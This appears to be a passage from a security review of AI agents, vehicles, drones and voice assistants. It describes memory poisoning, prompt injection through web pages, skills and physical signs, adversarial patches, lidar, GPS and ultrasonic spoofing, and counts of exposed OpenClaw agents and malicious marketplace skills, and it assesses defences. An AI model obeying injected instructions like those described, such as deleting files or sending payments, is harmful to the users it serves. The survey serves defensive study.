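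Restoring a genuine checkpoint can create a security hole. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that removes malware from a software project, scans the result and records that it is clean. If recovery brings back the earlier files but keeps the scan record, the agent may release the malware as verified. The record is genuine, but it is now applied to files that the agent never scanned. The group demonstrated this failure in Hermes Agent, unauthorised mail forwarding in the coding agent Cline, and a double payment in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Restoring an agent doesn't undo its external actions, so it may repeat a payment that it no longer has a record of making.

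### Repairing memory without erasing it

An owner might prefer to remove only the poisoned entry. *MemSecBench* tested this by asking agents to clean up their own memories, across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases and kept all the required legitimate memories in 62.5%, but they did both in only 56.1%.

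The results depended on the combination of memory system, model and agent. With the memory system A-MEM and the model GPT-5.5, full repair succeeded in 93% of cases in OpenClaw and 24% in Hermes Agent. Each combination was tested only once on each case, and the language model that judged the outcomes agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time. These sources of error are too small to explain a gap of 69 percentage points.

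Records of where each memory entry came from make poisoned memory easier to repair. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent memory, includes a recovery test with 30 hostile entries. The score combines how much poison a method removes, how much useful memory it keeps and whether the poison comes back. Doing nothing and erasing everything both score zero. A set of detectors that examine only the content of entries scored 0.036, because they look for typical injection phrases and leaked secrets rather than plausible false facts. Provenance records and rollback worked much better. The same group developed the format and the benchmark, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

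### Combining defences across the agent's cycle

*SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines rollback with input filters, checks on proposed actions and limits on tools. When the system confirms an attack, it rolls back the agent's state, including its memory, to the latest checkpoint. It also withdraws the agent's most dangerous permissions, then restores them gradually after a series of safe actions. The latest checkpoint helps only if it predates the attack, so this design is better suited to an attack caught within minutes than to one that has been dormant for weeks.

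In tests on 200 tasks with simulated tools, the combined defences reduced the attack success rate from 49.2% to 26.4% for a basic agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding only a safety policy to the prompt reduced the rate to 38.7%, so nearly half of the improvement required no new architecture. For an agent with a growing store of skills, the combined defences reduced the rate from 60.9% to 38.0%, leaving it more exposed than the basic agent. When attackers inserted false conversation history, the agent with stored skills still behaved unsafely in about 56% of runs. Lin and colleagues used another language model to judge the results. Because the tools were simulated, the tests can't establish whether rollback would work on a real mail account.

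### A separate boundary for updates

Chen and colleagues conclude that the operating system needs to treat an update to an agent's own state as a distinct decision. They suggest routing all such updates through a trusted program, restricting them to a set phase, or requiring separate permissions for each kind of state. A detector could also take into account a file's purpose and the agent's current task. They didn't build or test any of these designs.

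*ZoneClaw* tests a similar boundary. It divides an agent's memory into a fixed policy, a trusted zone and an untrusted zone, and the agent itself into four roles. An observer reads outside content and records claims in the untrusted zone but can't act on them. A planner and an executor do the work using only the policy and the trusted zone. A gatekeeper may move a claim into the trusted zone after checking it against material that the attacker can't edit. For example, a stranger's phone number could stay in memory, but the agent wouldn't call it unless the gatekeeper had accepted it.

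ZoneClaw reduced the number of successful attacks across four models from 372 to 6 out of 480, and the agent completed 458 of its 480 tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 97 of 120 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and none against ZoneClaw. Four other defences, adapted for the same tests, each let through between 60 and 97 attacks. The agent could still learn harmless facts with ZoneClaw in place. In a separate test, the gatekeeper accepted them all in each of 30 trials and accepted no malicious instructions in another 30.

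The gatekeeper is a language model, so an attacker might persuade it. Two attacks designed with knowledge of ZoneClaw each failed in all 15 trials. One planted false evidence of approval, and the other split an instruction into harmless-looking pieces. With so few trials, the true success rate of either attack could still be close to 20%. Attackers who revise their messages repeatedly have also broken many defences that passed simpler tests.

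The prototype separates the roles through their prompts and tools, but the operating system doesn't enforce the division. If the gatekeeper ran under its own account and only that account could write to the trusted zone, Linux could distinguish the gatekeeper's writes from direct writes by other parts of the agent, and block the latter. A false claim could then reach the trusted zone only if the gatekeeper approved it, and that decision would still depend on a model's judgement.

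## Experiments on vehicles, drones and voice assistants

The operating-system defences for AI agents check files and network requests. Vehicles, drones and voice assistants also take in light, sound and radio signals, which an attacker can alter without a password or access to the software. Researchers have fooled cameras, lidars and microphones on real equipment this way. It is much less clear how often a fooled sensor changes what the whole machine does, because most experiments on automated driving do not test this.

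### Objects that a vision model misreads

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a vision model give a wrong answer. Its designer usually starts with a model whose workings are public and adjusts the pattern until the model fails, simulating different distances, angles and lighting so that the print still works as a camera approaches. Stickers can make a detector miss a stop sign (a hiding attack), and a poster can make it report a sign that isn't there (an appearing attack). Some patterns also work on other models, so an attacker can try them on a car whose software is secret.

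Opinion on the danger of such attacks to vehicles has changed more than once. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2017 paper that argued there was no need to worry about them, and two 2018 papers that then demonstrated them physically. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

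More recently, *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an umbrella that draws in consumer drones designed to follow and film a person. The experimenters tried a human-shaped version on three products without knowing how their software worked, and it deceived all three. These were the DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 metres away, and the DJI Neo and HoverAir, which follow at about 2 metres by default and both crashed. The experiment tested the whole system, because the experimenters observed complete products in flight.

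### False signals to a sensor

A lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. If a reflection arrives after time t, the distance to the object is

d = c · t / 2,

where c is the speed of light. By repeating this in many directions, the lidar builds a three-dimensional cloud of points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the sensor accepts a false pulse as legitimate because it arrives through the same physical channel as a real reflection. A pulse that appears 10 nanoseconds too early places a point 1.5 metres too close.

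Many automated vehicles also use lidar to work out their position by matching each scan to a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports an attack on this process with real ground vehicles. Lasers aimed from a carefully chosen place overwrote part of the scan and caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three localisation algorithms tested. This is strong evidence that the position estimate is vulnerable, but whether a car would leave the road also depends on its other sensors and planning software.

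Newer lidars can recognise their own pulses by varying their timing or marking them. This doesn't help against a mirror, which reflects the lidar's genuine pulses in the wrong direction. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how plain mirrors can create phantom obstacles or conceal real ones. The experimenters measured the effect in controlled physical tests, then showed that it could cause hazardous driving in Autoware, an open-source driving system.

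Satellite positioning and radar can be deceived in similar ways. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, review 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences. An attacker can shift the position a vehicle calculates from satellites by transmitting signals that match the genuine ones in frequency, phase and timing, then gradually overpowering the genuine signals so that the receiver detects no break. Noise and incomplete knowledge of the receiver often limit the attacker's precision to a few metres. An attacker can also imitate a radar's waveform to make a false object appear or a real one seem to move, or saturate the radar to hide an object. These signals weaken with distance, which limits the attack's range.

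### Commands that people nearby can't hear

A microphone can register speech that was never audible in the room. *MetaGuardian* (2025) describes attacks that carry a voice command on ultrasound, typically between 16 and 40 kHz. They exploit a small imperfection in the microphone's amplifier. Let m(t) be the speech and f the ultrasonic frequency, so that the incoming sound is

s(t) = [1 + m(t)] · cos(2πft).

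A perfect amplifier would only make this signal larger. A real one also adds a small amount of its square, and

s(t)² = ½ [1 + m(t)]² · [1 + cos(4πft)].

Multiplying this out gives several terms, one of which is m(t), the original speech at its normal frequencies. The voice assistant processes it as if someone had spoken. A laser beam whose brightness varies with the speech can produce a similar electrical signal when it hits the microphone.

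According to *SUAD* (2025), an earlier ultrasonic attack reached 7.62 metres using an array of speakers with a clear line of sight to the target. *MetaGuardian* gives a range of over 100 metres for lasers. Neither figure measures how often a command succeeds. *SUAD* also describes an attack that needs no line of sight, in which a transmitter fixed under a table sends ultrasound through the table top.

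Voice assistants are convenient targets because they listen all day, so an attacker can wait until nobody is home to hear the spoken reply or see the door unlock. A filter in front of the microphone's amplifier would weaken an attacker's ultrasound before it could turn into speech, but *MetaGuardian* notes that commercial microphones are difficult to modify. *SUAD* proposes inaudible blocking signals that disrupt ultrasonic attacks sent through a table without interfering with normal speech.

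### From one component to the whole vehicle

Most automated vehicles process sensor data through a chain of programs. Perception finds objects in each image or scan, and tracking connects these detections over time. Prediction estimates where each object will go, planning chooses a path, and control steers and brakes. A component test of a hiding attack might count the images in which a detector misses a stop sign. A system-level evaluation runs the whole chain, including how the vehicle's movement changes what its sensors record next, and checks whether the vehicle drives over the stop line.

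Shen and colleagues found that few studies had evaluated the whole system. They counted 63 entries in the 53 papers they reviewed, because some papers cover several components. Only 16 entries (25.4%) include any system-level evaluation, and the share falls to 7.4% for attacks on camera object detection, the most studied component. By contrast, surveys of related fields found that all the attack papers on drones and 94% of those on speech recognition had tested the whole system. Cost partly explains the difference, since Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable research vehicle at about $250,000. A crash during a test is also more dangerous with a car than with a small drone.

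To find out how much the choice of test matters, the group reproduced three stop-sign attacks in a driving simulator, under 45 combinations of speed (10 to 30 mph), lighting and weather. All three attacks did very well in component tests. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of images taken within 10 metres, and RP2 and SIB could hide it in 50 consecutive images at 10 mph. But when the whole driving system was running, RP2 and SIB never made the car cross the stop line, and ShapeShifter succeeded only at 10 mph.

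The difference came from the tracking program, which had registered the sign from farther away and kept it on record after the detector stopped recognizing it. At 10 mph, the car approached slowly enough that the tracker dropped the sign while ShapeShifter was still fooling the detector. Simulated results depend on how realistic the images are, so the group compared the detector's output in simulation with its output from 20 real drives past a ShapeShifter sign. The average correlation was 0.75, which is reasonable support for the simulated camera, but the comparison didn't test the simulated braking.

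Tests on simplified software can mislead in other ways. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an attack in which objects around a parked car make a self-driving vehicle predict that the car will move. The attack would have no effect on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, because Apollo doesn't run its prediction program on stationary objects. They also found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested on systems that combine several sensors.

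Component tests can also make an attack look weaker than it is, because later programs may amplify a small error. A lidar attacker has difficulty faking an object within about 5 metres of a car, because a real object that close would return a dense cloud of points. A fake moving vehicle farther away is easier to create. The prediction program may then predict that the fake vehicle will cross the car's path, which causes the planner to brake hard.

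Zhang, Luo and colleagues demonstrated similar effects on recorded driving data. When they switched a nearby vehicle's label from car to motorcycle for half a second, the tracker discarded the vehicle's history and the system stopped predicting its movement. A one-second delay in the lidar data made the detector miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. The researchers inserted these errors themselves, so the trials do not show that a roadside attacker could cause them.

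### Published attacks on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published hiding attacks on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They chose RP2, SIB and FTE because these attacks had already worked on unfamiliar models. For each attack, they used two public detectors to make patterns, which they printed on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They then drove each car towards the signs from about 50 metres away, three times per pattern, on the empty roof of a parking structure.

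The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, and succeeded in all three for the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against unfamiliar models.

| Attack | Success reported against unfamiliar models | Combinations that worked on production cars |
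|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful patterns hid a stop sign from the same car. The published figures poorly predicted which attack would work, since the attack with the best figures failed in every test.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the cars' memory. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed the spot. An ordinary tracking program typically drops an object after about three seconds.

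This kind of memory affects hiding and appearing attacks in opposite ways. Suppose that a car has m chances to recognise a sign, and that an attack succeeds at each with probability x, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, but an appearing attack only has to succeed once:

P(real sign stays hidden) = x^m

P(false sign is accepted) = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With five chances and x = 50%, the hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and the appearing attack about 97% of the time. The formula for the appearing attack is the same one used earlier for an agent that receives many hostile messages. Repetition helps the defender in a hiding attack, because a single clear view of the sign is enough, but it helps the attacker in an appearing attack. The car's persistent state then keeps the false sign after the poster is gone.

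The group reassessed the attacks with a more detailed version of this calculation, using detection rates measured outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres. It tested each pattern against the model it was designed to attack, which is the most favourable case for the attacker.

| Hiding attack | Average success across distances | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
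| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign almost every time beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time at 5 to 10 metres, so a car with memory would very probably recognise it at some point. By the same method, SIB's appearing attack would succeed 87.6% of the time.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on production cars, because the one car without it resisted all six patterns tried on it and the car that was fooled by two patterns had it. The cars' detectors may have differed too much from the public ones, but Wang and colleagues couldn't check this because the software is secret.

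The experiment has other limits. The cars drove at only 5 mph, in sunshine, and three runs can miss an attack that works only some of the time. A pattern with a 50% success rate would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. The group also tested the cars only with hiding attacks, so the low success rate does not cover attacks that plant false signs, which the cars' memory should make easier.

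Simulation also failed to predict some of these results. RP2 and SIB never worked in Shen and colleagues' simulator, yet each worked reliably against one production car. The lower speed of the tests on production cars may explain this, since the slowest simulated drive was at 10 mph.

### Newer driving systems

In the cars and simulations described so far, separate programs for tracking, memory and planning can correct a mistake by the detector. Some newer systems replace much of this chain with one neural network that goes directly from sensor data to a path. The review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues excludes these systems, so its findings about which attacks lose their effect in later stages may not apply to them.

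*Off the Rails* (2026) reports on patches designed to mislead planners of this type. On recorded drives, the patches raised the share of cases in which the planner DiffusionDrive's time to collision became dangerously short from 4.9% to 22.8%. On one representative drive, they mainly caused frontal collisions and never made the vehicle leave the road or enter the wrong lane. The planner is almost the whole driving system here, so fewer later programs can correct its errors. But a recorded drive can't show how a real car would have responded over the following seconds, or whether a separate emergency brake would have prevented the crash.

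An attacker who travels with the victim can also adjust the attack during the drive. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes JackZebra, an attack in which a vehicle drives in front of the victim and displays patches that steer it towards a destination the attacker chooses. The attacking vehicle monitors the victim's position and changes the patch as needed, while both vehicles obey the traffic rules. In a simulator, JackZebra diverted the victim on 34 of 39 routes (87%). The experimenters also tried it on a DonkeyCar, a small model car. This was a closed-loop test, in which the victim's responses affected the rest of the drive, and it shows that running the whole system doesn't always weaken an attack. A production car with several kinds of sensor would be a harder target.

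*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on physical hardware because earlier results differ on whether attacks affect how a car drives. In one, an attack made a detector miss over 70% of its targets but did not affect the complete driving system. In another, patches on the road surface made a car with automated lane centring leave its lane before a driver could react.

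### Robots that read instructions from their surroundings

A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, can plan a robot's actions from a spoken or written command. An attacker can give the model instructions by placing a written sign in front of the robot's camera, which is a physical form of indirect prompt injection. Unlike an adversarial patch, the sign needs no calculated pattern, and people can read it.

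Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested this on robots that sort objects. Their 20 texts included false signs, redefinitions of the task, claims of authority and conflicting orders. They tried them in three arrangements of the scene, with three ways of phrasing the user's command, and found the robots meaningfully vulnerable. Three simple defences helped:

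| Defence | Effectiveness |
|---|---|
| A warning in the model's prompt | 75% to 100%, depending on the model |
| A second step that verifies the plan | 85% to 100% |
| Covering all text in the image before the model sees it | 100% |

Covering the text stops the attack completely, but it also hides any text the robot might need to read, such as an address on a parcel. The other two defences rely on a model's judgement, and testing them on twenty fixed texts can't show how well they would resist adaptive attacks.

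Adapting an attack is harder in a physical space, where repeated attempts may attract attention. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack designed for this situation and evaluates it on ten models in simulated and real settings. The attacker can't query the target system and doesn't know what its user will ask, so must choose text likely to work across many tasks. As with software agents, an attacker could also practise on a private copy of the system.

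*Devil in the Lens* (2026) examines wearable cameras with AI models that answer questions about the wearer's surroundings. In one test, the correct exit was on the left, but planted text led the model to send the wearer right. The attack counted as successful only if the model didn't give the text as its reason, so the wearer would have had no warning. Models with stronger reasoning weren't reliably more resistant, so more capable models may not solve the problem.

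### Cross-checks and training

A vehicle with several kinds of sensor can compare their readings. If a lidar attack removes a pedestrian from the point cloud, the camera may still detect the person. This comparison can fail if one object misleads both sensors, as researchers have demonstrated with specially shaped obstacles, or if the software gives more weight to the attacked sensor than to the others. Some manufacturers have reduced this protection by using fewer kinds of sensor. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri note in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that Tesla's driving systems omit lidar and radar and rely on several cameras.

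A vehicle can also compare its measurements over time, using software that combines satellite positions with motion-sensor readings and can disregard a sudden jump of 50 metres. An attacker can instead start with a small error and increase it slowly, which takes longer but makes each reading less likely to be rejected. Zhang, Luo and colleagues say the main difficulty of this attack is keeping up the false signal. The attacker has more time to do this when the vehicle drives for longer without an independent check of its position.

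*Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) checks one vehicle's lidar scan against those of nearby vehicles. In simulation, the method identified every attack pattern tested. It assumes that an attacker can usually spoof only one vehicle at a time, and it needs nearby vehicles that are connected and report their scans truthfully. It also adds the messages between vehicles to the attack surface.

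Adversarial training adds examples of attacks to a model's training data. According to Shen and colleagues, it can make attacks succeed less often, but it does not remove the weakness or alert anyone to an attack. Other methods can prove that a model will resist all changes to its input below a certain size. In 2022 these proofs covered only small changes to digital images, which are quite different from a sticker on a sign or a false laser pulse.

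Shen and colleagues found eight defence papers, of which only three had tested adaptive attacks. Four of the defences caused little or no delay. Another defence compared stereo camera data with lidar data and detected attacks even when they targeted both sensors at once, but it couldn't process data as fast as the sensors delivered it. Such a delay may make even a correct warning useless to a moving vehicle.

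Lopez Pellicer and colleagues propose a score that takes such practical requirements into account. From a review of 237 papers, they selected 30 defences, half from general computer vision and half designed for autonomous systems. They rate each on four criteria:

- whether it works in real time;
- whether it adapts to new threats;
- whether people can interpret its decisions;
- how much computing power and other resources it uses.

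The criteria reflect the needs of a vehicle or drone better than accuracy on a set of images does, but none directly measures resistance to adaptive attacks. A filter that is fast, uses few resources and is easy to understand could score well on three of the four and still offer little protection, so the score is most useful alongside attack tests on the complete system.

### Recovery while moving

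Once a system detects an attack, it has to reach a safe condition. An owner can stop a software agent and restore its files, but a drone can't safely switch off over a city, and a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash. Like Hamad and Steinhorst, Cardenas argues in *Request for Information on the National Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience Plan*, a 2024 submission to the US government, that a moving vehicle can't wait for human analysts.

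Cardenas and others have developed algorithms that take over when an attack is detected and steer the system towards a safe state. Designers must list the safe states in advance, and recovery fails if the list is missing or a designated landing area is full of people. Cardenas calls for research on recovery that can adapt to such conditions. He proposes a lower-level controller, based on mathematical models, that keeps the machine stable, and a higher-level AI system that chooses where the machine should go.

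His example is a drone that detects an attack while flying over a city. An AI agent examines the drone's camera view, assesses the risk of landing at various places, and suggests several landing zones with a reason for each. The submission is a research proposal and gives no test results. The method also depends on the camera still being trustworthy. If the attack came through the camera, the agent would choose a landing zone from false images, and a model that reads text could follow instructions painted on a roof. A safer design would have to identify any compromised sensors before relying on them, within the few seconds available while the drone is in the air.

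## Scans, audits and incident reports

Evidence about attacks on systems in everyday use comes from scans and audits, telemetry (the attack attempts that companies record while running their services) and reports on individual incidents. Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns OpenClaw, because it spread quickly early in the year and anyone can search the internet for its installations.

### Counts of exposed agents

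OpenClaw has a control page where the owner gives the agent orders and changes its settings. By default, only the computer that runs the agent can open this page. Owners who want to use their agent from elsewhere often change this default, and anyone who finds the page's address can then reach it. A company counts such pages by sending requests to public internet addresses and keeping the replies that look like OpenClaw's.

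In early 2026, three companies that sell security data published counts of OpenClaw deployments: Censys in *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Bitsight in a post by Cruz, *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, and SecurityScorecard in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. The highest figure is a later reading of SecurityScorecard's count, reported in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026).

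| Company | Date in 2026 | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages with one of the project's two older names in the title |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 | Different installations seen on the default port on at least one day |
| SecurityScorecard | 9 February | 40,214 | Installations recognised by their icon, certificate or domain name |
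| SecurityScorecard | by 12 February | over 135,000 | The same company's continuing count |

Some of the difference is real growth. Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, so counts taken ten days apart should differ. But growth alone is unlikely to explain how quickly SecurityScorecard's count jumped from 40,000 to 135,000. Its scan had been running for only 24 hours when the count passed 40,000, and it probably kept finding installations that already existed.

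The companies also counted different things. The project was called Clawdbot until 27 January, then Moltbot, then OpenClaw a few days later. Censys's published query matches only the first two names, so it would miss installations that already had the third. Bitsight added up its daily scans, so an agent run for one afternoon counts as much as one that ran for the whole period. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations were on 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, so counting addresses would have lowered the figure by more than a quarter.

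Two searches of the same database can produce very different counts. In an interview from a security conference in March, reposted by Claw Times, Etay Maor of Cato Networks looked up OpenClaw on Censys and found almost 500,000 installations. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports 63,070 from a Censys search on 31 March. That search covered four ports and included only installations that Censys had confirmed since the previous day. Maor's search terms aren't public, so nobody can check which installations account for the difference.

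CyberDesserts compares its figure of 63,070 with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by 53% in six weeks. The comparison is weak because two companies can recognise the software differently even if both look for similar features. A series from one company is better evidence of a trend. The percentages in Bitsight's *Openclaw Products Global Footprint*, a table of observations by country, imply about 95,800 observations in June 2026, and a later version of the table implies about 70,200 at the end of July. Observations fell by 42% in China and by 9% in the United States.

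### Exposed, vulnerable and compromised

Most of the control pages Censys found required an access token, so a page that a scanner can reach may still be closed to strangers. The strength of this protection varies. OpenClaw accepted a single-letter password when Cruz tested it, and versions from before its last name change could run with no password. Some owners also put a relay program in front of the agent. Connections through the relay appear to come from the agent's own computer, which the agent trusts.

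*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, cites scans that found over 900 installations without any authentication, some of which were leaking keys and conversation histories. Those 900 would be around 4% of the Censys count, although the two counts may not cover the same installations.

SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of the installations it observed as vulnerable to remote code execution. Infosecurity Magazine, reporting on the same research, put the share of vulnerable installations at 63%, evidently using a broader definition. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a review sympathetic to OpenClaw, checked SecurityScorecard's claims against the code. It confirmed the three flaws cited in the company's report but noted that patches for all three were available before the report was published. It also found that none of five further flaws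 listed on the company's website could be exploited in the current version.

Both sides can be right, since 78% of the exposed installations still had one of the older names and were therefore running old code. OpenClaw can't update installations centrally, so each owner has to install the patches.

Evidence that attackers got in is much scarcer. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of its 40,214 installations (1.4%) to earlier breach activity. This doesn't establish that anyone broke into the agents, because the breaches might have involved other programs on the same machines or previous customers who rented the same internet addresses.

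The counts also leave out many agents that are at risk. An agent behind a private network or a tunnelling service doesn't appear in a scan, but it still reads its owner's mail and web pages, so it is exposed to indirect prompt injection, which needs no open port. CyberDesserts says of the owners who disappeared from the counts after February that closing the port hides an agent from scanners but doesn't change its permissions or installed skills.

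### Reported flaws

Researchers have examined the OpenClaw software as well as its installations. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) covers 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They came in three waves of 73, 150 and 247, and the second began before the project had finished merging fixes for the first. The rise may reflect more people looking for flaws rather than worsening software.

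Of the 470 advisories, 11 (2.3%) concern the model's context, where indirect prompt injection enters, and 28 (6%) concern the distribution of plug-ins and skills. Most of the rest describe faults in conventional parts of the software. Advisories cover faults that a programmer can repair, so a weakness in the model itself produces few of them however often attackers exploit it. The low count therefore doesn't mean that prompt injection is a small risk.

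Users' complaints show a similar pattern. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classifies 521 weaknesses described in 162 Reddit posts and 180 entries in OpenClaw's public issue tracker. Access control problems account for 35.3%, exposed interfaces or information for 18.4%, and injection of all kinds for 16.7%. Users can report only what they notice, and a false memory note may be harder to notice than an open control page.

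Penetration testers, whom an organisation authorises to attack its systems, can look for faults that users miss. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) points out that OpenClaw by default runs its main session outside a sandbox and can reach its own program files, so an injected instruction could in theory make it switch off its security features. The paper infers this risk from the design and does not report that its testers saw it happen to a user.

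### Audits of the skill marketplace

OpenClaw users can download skills from a public marketplace, ClawHub. An installed skill gets whatever access the agent already has. Fortune (2026) reported that the monitoring group OpenSourceMalware had found 14 fake skills within days of OpenClaw becoming popular. Soon afterwards, the security company Koi carried out the first large audit and found 341 malicious skills. Ullrich (2026) discussed the audit in the SANS Internet Storm Center's podcast on 3 February.

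Koi examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. It traced 335 of the 341 to a single campaign, so the percentage is a poor measure of how many criminals were active. One group can raise it within days, and the marketplace can lower it by deleting that group's uploads.

Other audits give very different shares because they use different criteria. CyberDesserts cites a finding by the security company Snyk that 36% of available skills contained prompt injection. Snyk's own *ToxicSkills* report (2026) says that the company scanned 3,984 skills and that human reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads, about 2%. An automatic scanner can flag a skill that is merely careless, for example because it fetches instructions from an outside page. For someone choosing a skill, the 2% figure estimates the chance of picking one confirmed as malicious, while the 36% figure is closer to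 the chance of picking one that an attacker could exploit.

Criminals kept using the marketplace after these audits. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another group of malicious skills, including two programs for stealing data from Apple computers. By August, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, some attackers had switched to publishing harmless copies of legitimate skills and adding code for stealing passwords later. An audit at upload would have passed these skills, so a marketplace also has to check every update.

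The security company Zenity Labs counted 1.7 million downloads for one family of such copies. Download counts are weak evidence of harm, because one person may download a skill many times and an attacker can inflate the counter. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that does research for the US government, describes how the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a poisoned skill early in 2026 and exploited faults in the marketplace to give it more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, which made it look trustworthy. O'Reilly told 404 Media that better permissions, sandboxes and auditing could contain a compromise, but that some trade-off between an agent's abilities and its risk would remain.

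The latest count is from November. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports research by Acronis, which sells backup and security software. The skills posed as useful tools and installed trojans and programs that steal data or mine cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. The count is higher than Koi's 341, but that doesn't necessarily mean the marketplace has become more dangerous. That depends on how many skills Acronis examined and how many of the malicious ones others had already reported.

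### Injected instructions on the web

Telemetry records attempted attacks as they happen or soon after. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections on public websites. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, for known patterns of injected text. Most of the first matches were false alarms, including research papers and blog posts that quoted injections to explain them. SecurityWeek reports that the team then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove the false alarms.

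The remaining text included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away from a site or improve its search ranking, and helpful guidance for agents. Some of it was malicious. One group of sites told visiting agents to delete all files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes a passage saying that most authors seemed to be individuals who were experimenting or joking, and that they did not use the advanced techniques from recent research. Malicious text grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

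This growth rate measures pages with malicious text, not agents that obeyed it. A search for known patterns also misses new ones, so careful attackers are less likely than pranksters to appear in the results. The researchers deferred social media to a separate study, and Common Crawl contains no private mail, which is the home agent's main source of text from strangers. Google sells security services and AI models that read the web, so it could benefit commercially from either an alarming or a reassuring result.

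The source of an injected instruction matters as much as its content. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an academic study of pages containing such instructions, notes that they can come from the site's owner, a content contributor or an outside attacker. A shop that uses the same technique to ask AI agents not to copy its prices is hardly an attacker.

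Later reports describe attempts with a clearer criminal purpose. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Neither finding is a confirmed theft, but they suggest that the attackers Google saw in February, who were mostly amateurs, are no longer the only ones.

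Check Point, which sells products that inspect network traffic, reaches a similar conclusion from its customers' data. The summary of its *AI Security Report 2026* says that indirect prompt injection is increasing and that the company's systems detected more of the longer malicious texts. Such a count can also rise if the company gains customers or improves its detector.

The full Check Point report adds that high-risk prompts to AI applications doubled in a year and that the average organisation uses ten such applications a month. Check Point calls a prompt high-risk if it may leak sensitive data. An employee pasting a contract into a chatbot would count, so the doubling does not measure attacks on agents.

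### Attacks on decoys and on Moltbook

A honeypot is a decoy system that exists only to record attacks. Cruz quotes the operator of one that imitated OpenClaw and received its first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection. The more skilled ones, who had evidently read the source code, ignored the model and attacked the control software directly, for example by trying to bypass the login or force the use of an older, weaker protocol. For an agent with an exposed control page, conventional weaknesses may therefore be more urgent to fix than prompt injection.

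It is hard to say how much of this traffic an agent attracts. GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning, recorded 9,993 addresses probing OpenClaw's default port on 31 March and classified 3,282 of them as malicious, according to CyberDesserts. Other software uses the same port, so some of the probes may have been aimed at that software instead. A honeypot described by the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded only 52 queries that mentioned OpenClaw or other AI services in the five weeks to 13 April, or about three every two days. Even at that rate, an owner who leaves an unprotected page open for a week should expect probes.

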